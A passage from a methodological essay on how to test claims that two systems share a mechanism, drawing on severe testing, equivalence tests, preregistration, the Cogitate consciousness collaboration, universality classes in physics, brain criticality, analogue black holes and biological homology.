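Mayo thinks evidence can support a theory that was devised after the evidence was collected. Suppose a teacher adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students and concludes that the class average is 540. She built this claim from the scores, yet they support it as strongly as any evidence could, because they would not give 540 if the average were something else. The danger comes from searching many comparisons for a strong result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many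 childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. Some strong correlations were bound to appear by chance, so finding one was not a severe test of anything.

The eclipse expeditions of 1919 are a standard example of a severe test. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 1.75 seconds of arc, while the Newtonian prediction was 0.87. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* (Negro, 2024) reports that the two expeditions measured 1.98 ± 0.18 and 1.61 ± 0.45. If these margins are standard errors, the first measurement is about six standard errors from the Newtonian value and the second is fewer than two, so the second alone would have been a much weaker test.

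A third set of images seemed to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers rejected it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends this decision because they had good evidence of the damage, but another philosopher, Robert Hudson, has questioned whether that evidence was strong enough. Researchers who compare learners face similar decisions when a drug fails to reach the brain or a network's training becomes unstable. They can avoid some disputes by stating beforehand which faults would invalidate a result, and by applying the same rule to results they like.

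### Showing that two effects agree

Many claims of a shared mechanism imply that an intervention will have the same effect in both systems. Researchers sometimes support these claims by reporting no significant difference between the two effects. But a significance test only measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. A small or noisy experiment will seldom find a significant difference even when the true difference is large, so under this standard, weaker experiments are more likely to appear to support the claim.

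To show agreement, the researcher first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as agreement. The two one-sided tests procedure then asks whether the data rule out larger differences in both directions. If *d* is the observed difference, *m* is the margin and SE is the standard error, the researcher calculates

(*d* + *m*) / SE and (*m* − *d*) / SE

In large samples, both numbers must be greater than about 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −*m* and *m*.

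Suppose that gradual exceptions raise accuracy by 8 points in people and by 7 in networks. The difference of 1 point is within the 5-point margin the researcher has set.

| Standard error | The two test values | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 and 2.0 | −2.3 to 4.3 | Equivalent |
| 4 | 1.5 and 1.0 | −5.6 to 7.6 | Inconclusive |

Neither experiment finds a significant difference, but only the first shows equivalence. The second could not have shown it whatever the observed difference, because a 90% interval with a standard error of 4 is about 13 points wide and would have to fit within a 10-point range. The researcher could have calculated this before testing anyone. Even with a standard error of 2, the experiment would have only a 61% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference were zero.

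A difference can also be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent. If the equivalence margin is 5 points, a difference of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 is clearly both above zero and within the margin.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* contains an example of the first problem. One of its registered predictions was that the confidence interval for a gap between networks would extend no higher than 0.010. The gap was 0.004, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.013, so the prediction failed. An ordinary significance test would have found no significant difference, because the interval includes zero.

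Drug regulators rely on this kind of test when a company wants to sell a generic drug. Volunteers usually take both the generic and the original at different times, and the company measures the total amount of drug that reaches the blood and its peak concentration. For each measure, regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages to lie between 80% and 125%. Because 125% is the reciprocal of 80%, the result doesn't depend on which product's average is the numerator. An older approach accepted two products if they did not differ significantly and the study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a 20% difference. In 1987, Donald Schuirmann, a statistician at the FDA, compared this approach with the two one-sided tests and recommended the latter.

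Two drug products tested for bioequivalence contain the same active ingredient, so if equal amounts reach the blood, researchers have good reason to expect equal effects in the body. Two learners, however, may respond equally to a change for different reasons. Equivalence supports a shared mechanism only if the rival explanation predicts a difference larger than the margin, so the researcher should use that prediction to choose the margin. For example, if the rival explanation predicts a difference of 4 points, a result within a margin of 5 can't rule it out.

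### Rivals who agree on what would count as failure

The largest recent attempt to state failure outcomes in advance concerns theories of consciousness. Supporters of these theories had long tested them separately and found evidence for each. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a network affect one another as a whole, and locates it mainly in the back of the cortex. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part.

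Leading advocates of integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, including Giulio Tononi and Stanislas Dehaene, worked with neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium. They agreed on an experiment, each theory's predictions and which results would count as failures. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) gives the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, in Nature) reports the results.

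The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams recorded and analysed their brain activity, using fMRI for 120 participants, MEG for 102, and electrodes already implanted in the brains of the other 34, who were epilepsy patients. For fMRI and MEG, the teams refined the analysis on a third of the data, added the refined version to the registration, and then tested the predictions on the rest.

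| Question | Integrated information | Global workspace | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does activity reveal what the person sees? | Mainly the back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex as well | Both regions revealed the category. The back of the cortex also revealed which way a face was pointing, but the prefrontal cortex barely did. |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | Brief bursts when the image appears and disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. |
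| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout | Visual and prefrontal areas, briefly | The registered measure supported neither theory. |

The missing second burst is the most serious problem for the workspace theory. Weak measurements are unlikely to explain it, because prefrontal electrodes responded strongly when the same images appeared, and ten electrodes elsewhere showed both bursts. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio for two statistical models, rather than relying on a lack of significance. For every prefrontal electrode, the data were more than three times as probable under the model without a second burst as under the model with one.

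The most direct challenge to integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, but the measurements there were weaker, with only 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. An additional measure of connectivity, which the researchers label exploratory, found brief links between visual and prefrontal areas at about the time the workspace theory predicts. Negro, writing before the Nature paper appeared, describes the third prediction as more favourable to the workspace theory, but that support came from the exploratory measure.

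### The dispute over auxiliary assumptions

Neither side gave up its theory. Negro reports that Dehaene defended the workspace theory and argued that a proper evaluation should wait for the consortium's second experiment. Ferrante and colleagues had expected something like this, noting that theorists could change the brain regions in a theory and keep its mathematical or computational core. They tested each theory's claims about particular regions because the core is hard to test directly.

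Negro thinks this can be rational, and draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos to explain why. For Lakatos, a theory has a core surrounded by auxiliary assumptions, and a failed prediction need not refute the core. Scientists may change an auxiliary assumption, as long as the revised theory makes new predictions and at least some of them succeed. Otherwise, Lakatos calls the research programme degenerating.

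Negro also argues that the first Cogitate prediction was not a severe test in Mayo's sense. Several other theories predict that the prefrontal cortex contains information about what a person sees, and others predict that the back of the cortex is enough. A success would therefore have been likely even if both theories under test were false. This weakens the successes more than the failures. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes instead that the results reveal more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories.

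The failure criteria were also fairly lenient. For the duration prediction, success with any one feature of the image, such as its category, was enough to avoid failure. Integrated information theory passed on category, although information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, while the face was still on the screen. Ferrante and colleagues do not declare a winner, and they call for a formal method of combining results that differ in importance and reliability.

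In the earlier example, suppose that a shared mechanism produces the predicted result with probability 0.9 if the auxiliary assumptions hold and never otherwise. If the assumptions have a two-thirds chance of holding, the probability of the result under a shared mechanism is 0.6, and a failure lowers the probability of a shared mechanism from 0.2 to about 0.10. If separate checks raise the chance that the assumptions hold to 95%, the same failure lowers it to about 0.04. Researchers can make a failure more informative by testing the assumptions first, as Cogitate partly did by showing that its methods could detect the second burst elsewhere in the brain.

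Some checks that are difficult in people are possible in animals. Ferrante and colleagues named the lack of single-neuron recordings as a limitation of their own study. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test the same theories in monkeys and mice, and its authors again include advocates of both.

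### When the researcher may already know the result

A researcher who studies small networks can train a hundred of them overnight, register the result as a prediction the next morning, and then train a hundred more. The date on the registration would be genuine, but the prediction would run almost no risk of failing. Nobody could do the same with Cogitate, because repeating it would take another 256 people and would be hard to hide. *State of the field*, a 2013 paper by Heather Douglas and P. D. Magnus, cites the view that lying about whether one predicted a result would be akin to fabricating data. With networks, a researcher can also register an already observed result by accident, since pilot runs are a normal part of getting the code to work.

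The prediction has to concern something that the researcher has not yet seen. There are three common ways to arrange this, and they rule out different mistakes:

- Unseen seeds rule out the possibility that the original result was a lucky set of runs. They are the weakest safeguard, because new networks with the same design and data will usually repeat a result that was stable in the first place.
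- Unseen tasks test whether the claim depends on the data that suggested it.
- Unseen architectures test whether it depends on the design of the network.

A researcher comparing a network with an animal can safely look at the network's results before making a prediction, as long as the prediction is about an animal nobody has tested. When comparing two networks, the researcher could ask someone else to choose the test tasks, or take the random seeds from a public lottery drawn after registering the prediction.

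*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) uses several of these safeguards. In the main experiments, a simulated system disables some of its own 24 components, observes the damage and learns to predict the effect of disabling others. Tomaszewski fixed the main measures and decision rules in advance, then used 30 new seeds to test whether more practice helped. As the number of tested component pairs rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The program calculated the effects to be predicted only after the predictor was final, so they could not leak into the training.

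The preprint also reports failures. The system did not reliably identify components that work only in combination. A related method for choosing repairs had beaten a simpler one on pictures of clothing, but it showed no advantage in a test on 82 new seeds with a different architecture and different images. The seeds were evenly spaced (611, 618, 625 and so on), which makes it harder to pick favourable ones. The first attempt at this test had exposed a fault in the method, which Tomaszewski reasonably corrected before running the new seeds, so the test applies to the revised method.

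This is good evidence that the improvement with practice was not due to lucky seeds. It is weaker evidence that the improvement would occur in other systems, because every seed used the same artificial design, which Tomaszewski built to contain the relationships the system searched for. The work also has a single author, and nobody else appears to have repeated it. Most importantly, it does not compare two learners, so it is useful here as an example of method but cannot support a claim that two systems share a mechanism.

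Some of the predictions about networks that researchers wrote down in advance have failed. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* lists 24 failures among 88 predictions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that six of its ten hypotheses were false and only two were supported. It registered them internally, with no copy in an outside registry, and says that its credibility therefore rests on reporting every outcome. Readers have to trust that such a log is complete, though a large number of reported failures makes it more believable.

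How researchers respond to failed predictions is also informative. Both hypotheses failed in the pilot for *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how persuasion affects language models. One predicted that models would express more confidence after misleading persuasion, but they expressed less. The paper reports both failures and labels nearly all its other findings as exploratory. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) began with a public registration and four rounds of outside review, but its main hypothesis ran into problems as soon as the researchers tried to train the networks. They narrowed the project twice and state that the final hypothesis is not the one they registered. The registration therefore gives the final hypothesis no extra support, but it lets readers see how much the project changed.

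### Whether registration can help a weak theory

In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), Aba Szollosi and colleagues object to preregistration as a whole. Defenders sometimes say that it makes statistical tests more informative, but Szollosi and colleagues argue that a test is informative only if the statistical hypothesis follows from the theory. When the connection is loose, a failed prediction counts against a guess the researcher added to the theory, and a successful one does little to support the theory. Other defenders say that writing a registration makes people think harder, but Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect this to produce better theories.

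A prediction registered in advance can still be a weak test, especially of a claim that two systems share a mechanism. Someone could register the prediction that the learning curves of a mouse and a network will have a correlation above 0.8, fix the analysis in detail and report the result honestly. Almost any two learners that improve steadily would pass, whether or not they share a mechanism. Registration would rule out cheating, but the test would still have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

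Daniël Lakens in effect replies to this in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (2019). He argues that the purpose of preregistration is to let other people judge how severe a test was, and that it need not make the test severe or the theory good. A reader who sees the prediction about learning curves can tell that it carried no risk of failing. If the researcher had reported only the correlation, the reader could not have known whether it was the only prediction or the best of twenty.

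This reply shows that registration helps readers evaluate a test, but Szollosi and colleagues are right that registration cannot supply a missing link between theory and prediction. A registration for a claim about two learners should therefore derive the prediction from the theory, state each auxiliary assumption, and explain why the rival theory predicts something else. If the researcher cannot do this, the theory is not ready for a confirmatory test, and an openly exploratory experiment would be a better use of the animals.

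## How physics tests whether systems belong to one class

Physical theory makes unusually precise predictions about systems near a critical point, where a small change in temperature, voltage or speed has a very large effect. It gives exact numbers that very different systems should share. Physicists sort these systems into universality classes, whose members have the same critical behaviour despite different microscopic parts.

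### A magnet and a fluid

When water boils in an open pan, the liquid is far denser than the vapour. At higher pressures, water boils at higher temperatures and the two densities are closer together. At water's critical point, 374 °C, the densities become equal and the difference between liquid and vapour disappears. A magnet also has a critical point. Its magnetisation weakens as it warms, and above that temperature none remains.

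Just below the critical temperature *T*c, both changes follow the same formula:

difference in density ∝ (*T*c − *T*)^*β*

magnetisation ∝ (*T*c − *T*)^*β*

The number *β*, called a critical exponent, is about 0.326 both for ordinary fluids and for magnets whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis. In both, halving the distance to the critical temperature reduces the quantity on the left to about 80% of its former value. Mean-field theory, a simpler calculation that ignores random fluctuations, gives a *β* of 0.5, which would reduce the quantity to 71%.

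The two systems also share other exponents. One of them, *ν*, describes the correlation length, which is roughly the distance over which one part of the system influences another. This length grows without limit as *T* approaches the critical temperature *T*c, in proportion to |*T* − *T*c|^(−*ν*).

Renormalisation, a method that Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed in the 1960s and 1970s, explains the agreement. For the magnet, one round goes as follows:

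1. Divide the magnet into blocks two atoms wide.
2. Replace the atoms in each block with a single arrow that gives their overall direction.
3. Work out how these arrows influence each other, and treat them as the atoms of a new magnet.

The correlation length, counted in blocks, is now half what it was in atoms. For this class, the new magnet is therefore about 3 times further from its critical point. If tripling the distance halves the correlation length, then 3^(−*ν*) = 1/2, which gives *ν* ≈ 0.63.

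Most microscopic details, such as exactly how the force between two atoms varies with distance, instead shrink with each round. Even the most persistent one falls to about 56% of its previous size each time, so after ten rounds only 0.3% is left. Materials that began with different forces end up with the same rules, and the exponents depend only on those rules. According to *Transitional channel flow* (2020), the features that survive are the number of dimensions of space and the symmetry of the order parameter, which is the quantity (here magnetisation) that vanishes at the transition. The range of the forces can also matter.

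Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction have a different symmetry from up-or-down magnets, and their *β* is about 0.37. An up-or-down magnet therefore belongs in the same class as water and not with these magnets, although its parts are much more like theirs. The theory implies that most differences in parts don't affect the exponents, so two systems are about as likely to have matching exponents whether their parts are the same or different. A match is therefore good evidence of shared large-scale behaviour, dimension and symmetry, but almost no evidence of shared parts.

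Systems with the same parts do not always belong to the same class. *Phase transition to turbulence via moving fronts* (2024) simulates a fluid between two sliding walls, in a setup altered so that turbulence cannot form its usual bands. The transition to turbulence is either discontinuous or in the directed percolation class, depending on how strongly the turbulence fluctuates.

### The wait for directed percolation

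Simon Broadbent and John Hammersley introduced directed percolation in 1957 as a model of water seeping down through porous rock. Each channel between two pores is open with probability *p*. Below a critical value of *p* the water always stops somewhere, and above it the water may continue indefinitely. If depth stands for time, the same model describes an infection that people can pass to their neighbours and can catch again after recovering. Once the infection has died out everywhere it cannot return, so physicists call the infection-free state an absorbing state.

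In the early 1980s, Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured that a continuous transition into a single absorbing state belongs to the directed percolation class, provided that interactions are short-range and the system has no extra symmetries or built-in irregularities. Hundreds of computer models fit the conjecture. But Hinrichsen (1999), in *On possible experimental realizations of directed percolation*, reviewed candidate real systems and found none that clearly reproduced the class's exponents.

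The most promising candidate for directed percolation was an experiment in which paper soaked up ink or coffee. The roughness of the wet edge had an exponent of 0.63 ± 0.04, almost exactly the predicted 0.633. However, the experiment measured only this one exponent, and similar experiments gave values from 0.6 to 1.25. A model of reactions on platinum also predicted a directed-percolation transition, to a surface completely covered with oxygen, but real platinum surfaces never reached that state.

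The first convincing case was a liquid crystal. In *Directed percolation criticality in turbulent liquid crystals*, Takeuchi, Kuroda and colleagues (2007) put a 0.012-millimetre layer of it between two glass plates and applied a voltage that made it turbulent. At higher voltages, patches of a second kind of turbulence, full of tangled defects, could survive. These patches spread to neighbouring areas or died out, but almost never appeared on their own, so a layer without them was in an absorbing state.

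Directed percolation has three independent exponents for such patches, and the 2007 experiments measured all three. The agreement was less good for one of them, the exponent for the correlation time. Two separate estimates, 1.51 and 1.18, fell on either side of the predicted 1.295. The physicists then extended the work in *Experimental realization of directed percolation criticality in turbulent liquid crystals* (2009), which reports 12 exponents, 5 scaling functions and 8 scaling relations. Some of the exponents were:

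| Quantity | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered by patches (*β*) | 0.59 ± 0.04 | 0.583 |
| Correlation length, in two directions | 0.75 ± 0.06, 0.78 ± 0.09 | 0.733 |
| Correlation time (*ν*∥) | 1.29 ± 0.11 | 1.295 |
| Decay of patches after a sudden drop in voltage (*α*) | 0.48 ± 0.05 | 0.451 |
| Survival of a single patch (*δ*) | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.451 |

A scaling function is the single curve onto which measurements at different voltages should fall once the axes are rescaled. The theory fixes the curve's shape, so checking whether the data fall on it tests much more than a slope. A scaling relation is an equation that links exponents. One such relation is *α* = *β*/*ν*∥. With *β* = 0.59 and *ν*∥ = 1.29, it gives *α* = 0.46, close to the 0.48 that the experimenters measured directly.

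Another relation, *α* = *δ*, holds for directed percolation but not for every transition into an absorbing state. To test it, the experimenters used a laser to create single patches, more than 560 times at each voltage, and recorded how long each patch survived.

Given the class, 8 relations link the 12 exponents, so only 4 can vary freely and the 12 exponents don't count as 12 independent successes. Checking the relations still made the test more severe, because a system from another class could have broken them. Simulations had also provided the predicted values beforehand, which left little to adjust except the critical voltage.

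Takeuchi and colleagues attribute their success partly to the size of their layer, which had room for about 2.7 million patches. None of the earlier experiments they list had more than 169 comparable units. The layer also responded within about ten milliseconds, so they could collect good statistics in a reasonable time.

In *The phase transition to turbulence in spatially extended shear flows*, Klotz, Lemoult and colleagues (2021) later found the same class in a film of ethanol between two cylinders, the outer one rotating. The active units are turbulent stripes about 8 mm apart, a spacing roughly a thousand times the width of the smallest patch in the liquid crystal. All five exponents they measured agreed well with the theory, including a *β* of 0.59 ± 0.03.

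They also criticised an earlier claim to have found directed percolation in water flowing along a channel. They thought the experimenters had watched each stretch of water too briefly for the turbulence to settle down. Other groups had since seen turbulence persist at speeds below the supposed critical point.

### Untrained networks near a critical point

Neural networks can fall into these classes too. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2023) gave untrained networks two different inputs and followed the activity from layer to layer, treating depth as time. If the two activity patterns become identical, they stay identical, so this is an absorbing state. The size of the random starting weights determines whether differences between inputs fade or persist.

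Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer have the exponents of mean-field theory. Convolutional networks, whose units connect only to nearby ones, appear to belong to the directed percolation class. The evidence for the convolutional networks is weaker than for the liquid crystal, because the researchers inserted the known exponents rather than measuring them, and chose the critical point that made the curves coincide. Some curves still deviated.

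Two networks in the same class may also learn quite differently. For the fully connected networks, Tamai and colleagues calculated a factor *κ*, which sets how fast two signals become alike at the critical point and varies within the class. If *κ* times the number of layers is too small, the network trains slowly, and if it is too large, it generalises badly. A depth that works for one network may therefore not suit another in the same class.

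### What a single power law can show

Claims of criticality often rest on much less, sometimes just a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. A power law does give a straight line there, but so do several other distributions over a limited range. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman set out a better procedure in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007):

1. Estimate the exponent, and the smallest value above which the power law is supposed to hold.
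2. Generate many artificial data sets from that power law. If fewer than 10% of them fit it worse than the real data do, reject it.
3. Compare the power law with rivals, such as the log-normal distribution, by their likelihood ratio.

They applied this to 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, and firmly rejected a power law for seven. In many other cases, a rival distribution fitted about as well. Only word frequencies in English text clearly fitted a power law better than all the alternatives.

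Even a genuine power law can have a trivial cause. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, recall an old example of a monkey typing at random. With 26 letters and a space bar, all equally likely, each extra letter makes any particular word 27 times rarer but multiplies the number of possible words by 26. A word's frequency therefore falls roughly as its rank to the power −ln 27/ln 26, or −1.01, much as it does in real text. Mixtures of exponentials are enough to produce this power law, and also the power laws in some learning curves.

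In *Critical Truths About Power Laws* (2012), Michael Stumpf and Mason Porter suggested that a candidate power law should hold over at least two powers of ten on both axes. They also objected that many reported power laws had neither good statistical support nor a plausible mechanism.

### Whether the brain is near a critical point

In 2003, John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported that activity in rat cortex tissue comes in bursts, which they called neuronal avalanches. The probability of an avalanche of size *s* fell approximately as *s*^(−3/2). A simple theory predicts this exponent at the critical point between activity that dies out and activity that keeps growing, where each active neuron sets off one other on average. Many neuroscientists have since argued that the brain stays near such a point because it processes information best there. Plenz and Chialvo (2009), in *Scaling properties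 of neuronal avalanches are consistent with critical dynamics*, offered five properties of avalanches as evidence, including an earthquake-like pattern of smaller events before and after large ones.

Touboul and Destexhe tested whether power laws and matching avalanche shapes require criticality. They simulated a network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons at settings well away from any transition. The network recovered from disturbances within milliseconds, whereas a system near its critical point recovers slowly. Yet avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws with exponents of 1.42 and 2.11, close to the 1.5 and 2 expected at criticality. The average shapes of long and short avalanches also fell onto one curve after rescaling. Replacing the neurons with random units that did not interact gave the same power laws.

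The network failed only the scaling relation

*γ* = (*α* − 1)/(*τ* − 1)

where *τ* and *α* are the exponents for size and duration, and *γ* describes how average size grows with duration. The measured exponents predict a *γ* of 2.64, but the actual value was 1.50. The relation therefore caught a false positive that two power laws and a matching curve had missed. It is a delicate test, however. The denominator is small, so the textbook exponents of 1.5 and 2 predict a *γ* of 2 instead of 2.64.

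Destexhe and Touboul (2021), in *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, showed that two non-critical systems pass all the tests that an earlier paper had used to find criticality in many kinds of neural tissue. The earlier paper had not tested any non-critical system as a control. The review *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* also finds no clear evidence that the scaling relation is either necessary or sufficient for criticality in the brain.

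In *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, Beggs accepts that random noise passed through a threshold can show many signs of criticality. But he points out that such noise produces these signs without interactions between neurons, does not process information, and lacks the long-lasting correlations found in living tissue. This is a good reply to the claim that avalanches are only noise, but a weaker argument for criticality, because neurons can interact and process information without being near a critical point.

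An experimenter could learn more by moving the tissue through the supposed transition, as Takeuchi and colleagues moved their system by changing the voltage. Woodrow Shew and colleagues tried this in 2009 with drugs that weakened either excitation or inhibition in cultures of rat cortex. The cultures could distinguish the widest range of stimulus strengths when excitation and inhibition were balanced, which was also when their avalanches best matched the critical pattern. It is not obvious why these would coincide if the power laws were only noise.

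More recently, *Two views of the brain are reconciled by a unifying principle* broadened the claim, observing that nearly every standard model of populations of neurons contains a bifurcation that meets its definition of criticality. This was to be expected, because bifurcations are very common in equations, including those for learning. It doesn't show that a living brain is near one.

In *Arousal-informed neuronal avalanches operate near criticality*, Stefens, Rajpal and colleagues (2026) recorded thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice and separated their activity into overlapping networks. The networks were at different distances from the critical point, and those linked to arousal were the closest. If that is right, "the brain is critical" is too broad a claim to test. But a theory that allows any distance from the critical point rules out very little unless it predicts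 beforehand which networks should be close and when.

### Sound horizons and black holes

Physicists could confirm the predictions of directed percolation because they had access to both the liquid crystal and the ethanol. Sometimes they can reach only one of the two systems they want to compare. Stephen Hawking calculated in 1974 that black holes should emit faint radiation. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, this radiation would have a temperature of about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero, far too cold to detect against the 2.7-degree background radiation that fills space.

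In 1981, William Unruh pointed out that a fluid can have a horizon for sound. Where the fluid flows faster than sound travels through it, sound waves cannot escape upstream, just as light cannot escape from a black hole. The equations for the two kinds of wave have the same form, and they predict that this "dumb hole" emits faint thermal sound. Jeff Steinhauer reported such an effect in an ultracold gas in 2016.

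Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2015) that an experiment of this kind can support the existence of radiation from black holes. The main doubt about Hawking's calculation is that it relies on waves so short that known physics may not apply to them. The equations for sound also fail at short wavelengths, because the fluid is made of atoms and isn't smooth at that scale. If the radiation still appears in the fluid, and there is a general argument that short-wavelength details don't affect it in either system, then the fluid and the black hole belong to something like a universality class. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) quotes them as claiming "much stronger support" than an ordinary analogy could give.

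Karen Crowther, Niels Linnemann and Christian Wüthrich reply in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018) that treating fluid experiments as evidence about black holes begs the question. A result in the fluid bears on black holes only if the same model describes both at the relevant level. No experiment on a fluid can check whether the model describes black holes, which is the point in doubt.

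An invented example shows how much depends on this premise. Suppose the claim U, that microscopic details do not matter in either system, has a probability of 0.5. If U is true, each system radiates with probability 0.95. If U is false, each radiates with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Before the experiment, the probability that black holes radiate is about 0.73. Observing radiation from the fluid raises the probability of U to 0.66 and the probability that black holes radiate to 0.79.

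Someone who thinks the details might matter for one system and not for the other, with no connection between the two, has no reason to accept U as a single claim. For that person, the probability stays at 0.73 however well the fluid experiment goes. Bayes' theorem cannot settle whether that person or someone who accepts U as a single claim is right, because they disagree about whether the two systems are connected.

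Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg accept that they need independent evidence that the radiation does not depend on such details. They rely on theoretical calculations in which the radiation still appears after physicists alter the behaviour of short waves in various ways. These calculations give some reason to believe U, but only for the alterations physicists have tried, and nobody knows whether any of these matches the true theory of gravity at short distances. Experiments with other fluids have the same limitation, since all fluids are made of atoms that obey known physics. Crowther and colleagues are therefore right that experiments on a fluid cannot establish the premise, though they may add a little support for someone who already has a reason to hold it.

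*What is so special about analogue simulations?* takes a third position, that analogue simulations provide ordinary arguments from analogy. On that view, they can support a conclusion about black holes only to the extent that the known similarities between the two systems are relevant to the radiation.

A researcher who compares a mouse with a network has an advantage over a physicist who uses a dumb hole to study black holes, because the researcher can experiment on both systems. Someone who studies small models to learn about a much larger one that nobody has trained yet is in a position closer to the physicist's.

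## How biology, medicine and toxicology test for a shared mechanism

When biologists compare different organisms, they usually begin by asking where a similarity came from. Homology is similarity due to common descent. A bat's wing and a human arm have the same bones because both species inherited them from one ancestor. Convergence is similarity that evolved independently, as with the wings of birds and insects.

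Neither label shows whether two parts work in the same way. For example, two of the small bones that carry sound through the human ear are homologous to bones in a lizard's jaw joint. In *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates*, Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026) stress that homology does not require similar form or function, and that such similarities can mislead.

### Two kinds of eye

In 1952 the zoologist Adolf Remane set out three main criteria for homology. Two structures are probably homologous if they have the same position among neighbouring parts, if they share many special details, or if a series of intermediate forms connects them. *On the hodological criterion for homology* traces the first criterion to Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire, who matched organs by their position and connections before Darwin published his theory of evolution.

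In 1982 the palaeontologist Colin Patterson proposed three tests that a supposed homology must pass. The structures have to be similar. They must not both occur in one organism, so a bird with both arms and wings would count against the claim that wings are modified arms. The family tree inferred from them also has to agree with the tree inferred from other features.

Vertebrate and octopus eyes both have an iris and a lens that focuses an image on a retina, so they look like good candidates for a shared mechanism, but they are less alike in their details.

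| Feature | Vertebrate eye | Octopus eye |
|---|---|---|
| Where the retina comes from | An outgrowth of the brain | An infolding of the skin |
| Light-sensitive cells | Point away from the light | Point towards the light |
| Nerve fibres | Cross the front of the retina and leave a blind spot | Leave from behind, with no blind spot |
| Typical lens proteins | Related to proteins that protect cells from heat | Related to an enzyme that removes poisons |

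The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates also fail Patterson's last test. Octopuses are related to clams and snails, most of which have much simpler eyes or none, and the closest living relatives of vertebrates have only simple light-sensing organs. If octopuses and vertebrates had inherited a camera-like eye from a common ancestor, many lineages would have had to lose it. Biologists therefore think it evolved twice.

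Both eyes nevertheless depend on versions of a gene called Pax6. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the fly's version in parts of fly larvae that don't normally form eyes, and the adults had extra eyes on their legs, wings and antennae. The mouse gene had the same effect, and in 1997 Stanislav Tomarev and colleagues reported that the squid gene did too.

Flies with the mouse gene grew fly eyes. This matched intervention therefore supports a narrow claim, that the gene starts eye development and the rest of the animal determines the kind of eye. Biologists use the term deep homology for cases like this, in which separately evolved structures depend on genes inherited from a common ancestor.

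A long list of shared genes would not make the case much stronger. In 2004, Atsushi Ogura and colleagues compared 1,052 genes active in the octopus eye with those active in the human eye and found 729 in both. But they estimated that the common ancestor of octopuses and humans already had 1,019 of the 1,052. Two organs that use the same inherited set of genes will have many active genes in common, even if the organs evolved separately.

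### Comparing processes

Learning is a process, so developmental processes are a closer parallel to it than a structure such as the eye. In *Homology of process*, DiFrisco and Jaeger (2021) ask when two such processes are homologous. Their main example is segmentation, which divides an embryo into repeated blocks.

In vertebrates, the blocks later form vertebrae, ribs and muscle. Cells near the tail end of the embryo switch certain genes on and off in a regular cycle, and neighbouring cells keep each other in step. The cycle slows and then stops as cells leave this region, and each cycle adds one segment. In the simplest model,

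segment length = speed of the stopping point × period of the cycle

A slower cycle should therefore produce longer segments. Christian Schröter and Andrew Oates confirmed this in 2010 with mutant zebrafish that had a slower cycle and fewer, longer segments.

The cycle is much the same in fish, birds and mammals, although evolution has replaced many of its parts and surprisingly few of the same genes oscillate in different species. DiFrisco and Jaeger therefore reject an earlier definition under which two processes are homologous only if their proteins are, and propose six criteria instead. The last column of the table below lists what each criterion might mean for two learners.

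| Criterion | In segmentation | Possible counterpart in learners |
|---|---|---|
| Same parts | The same genes oscillate | The same kinds of units and connections |
| Same outcome | A segmented embryo | The same final solution |
| Same position | The same place and stage of development | The same stage of training |
| Same dynamics | A cycle that slows and stops | The same equations for change |
| Complex dynamics | Several interacting processes | A pattern too detailed to match by luck |
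| Transitional forms | Insects that combine two methods | Learners built partway between the two |

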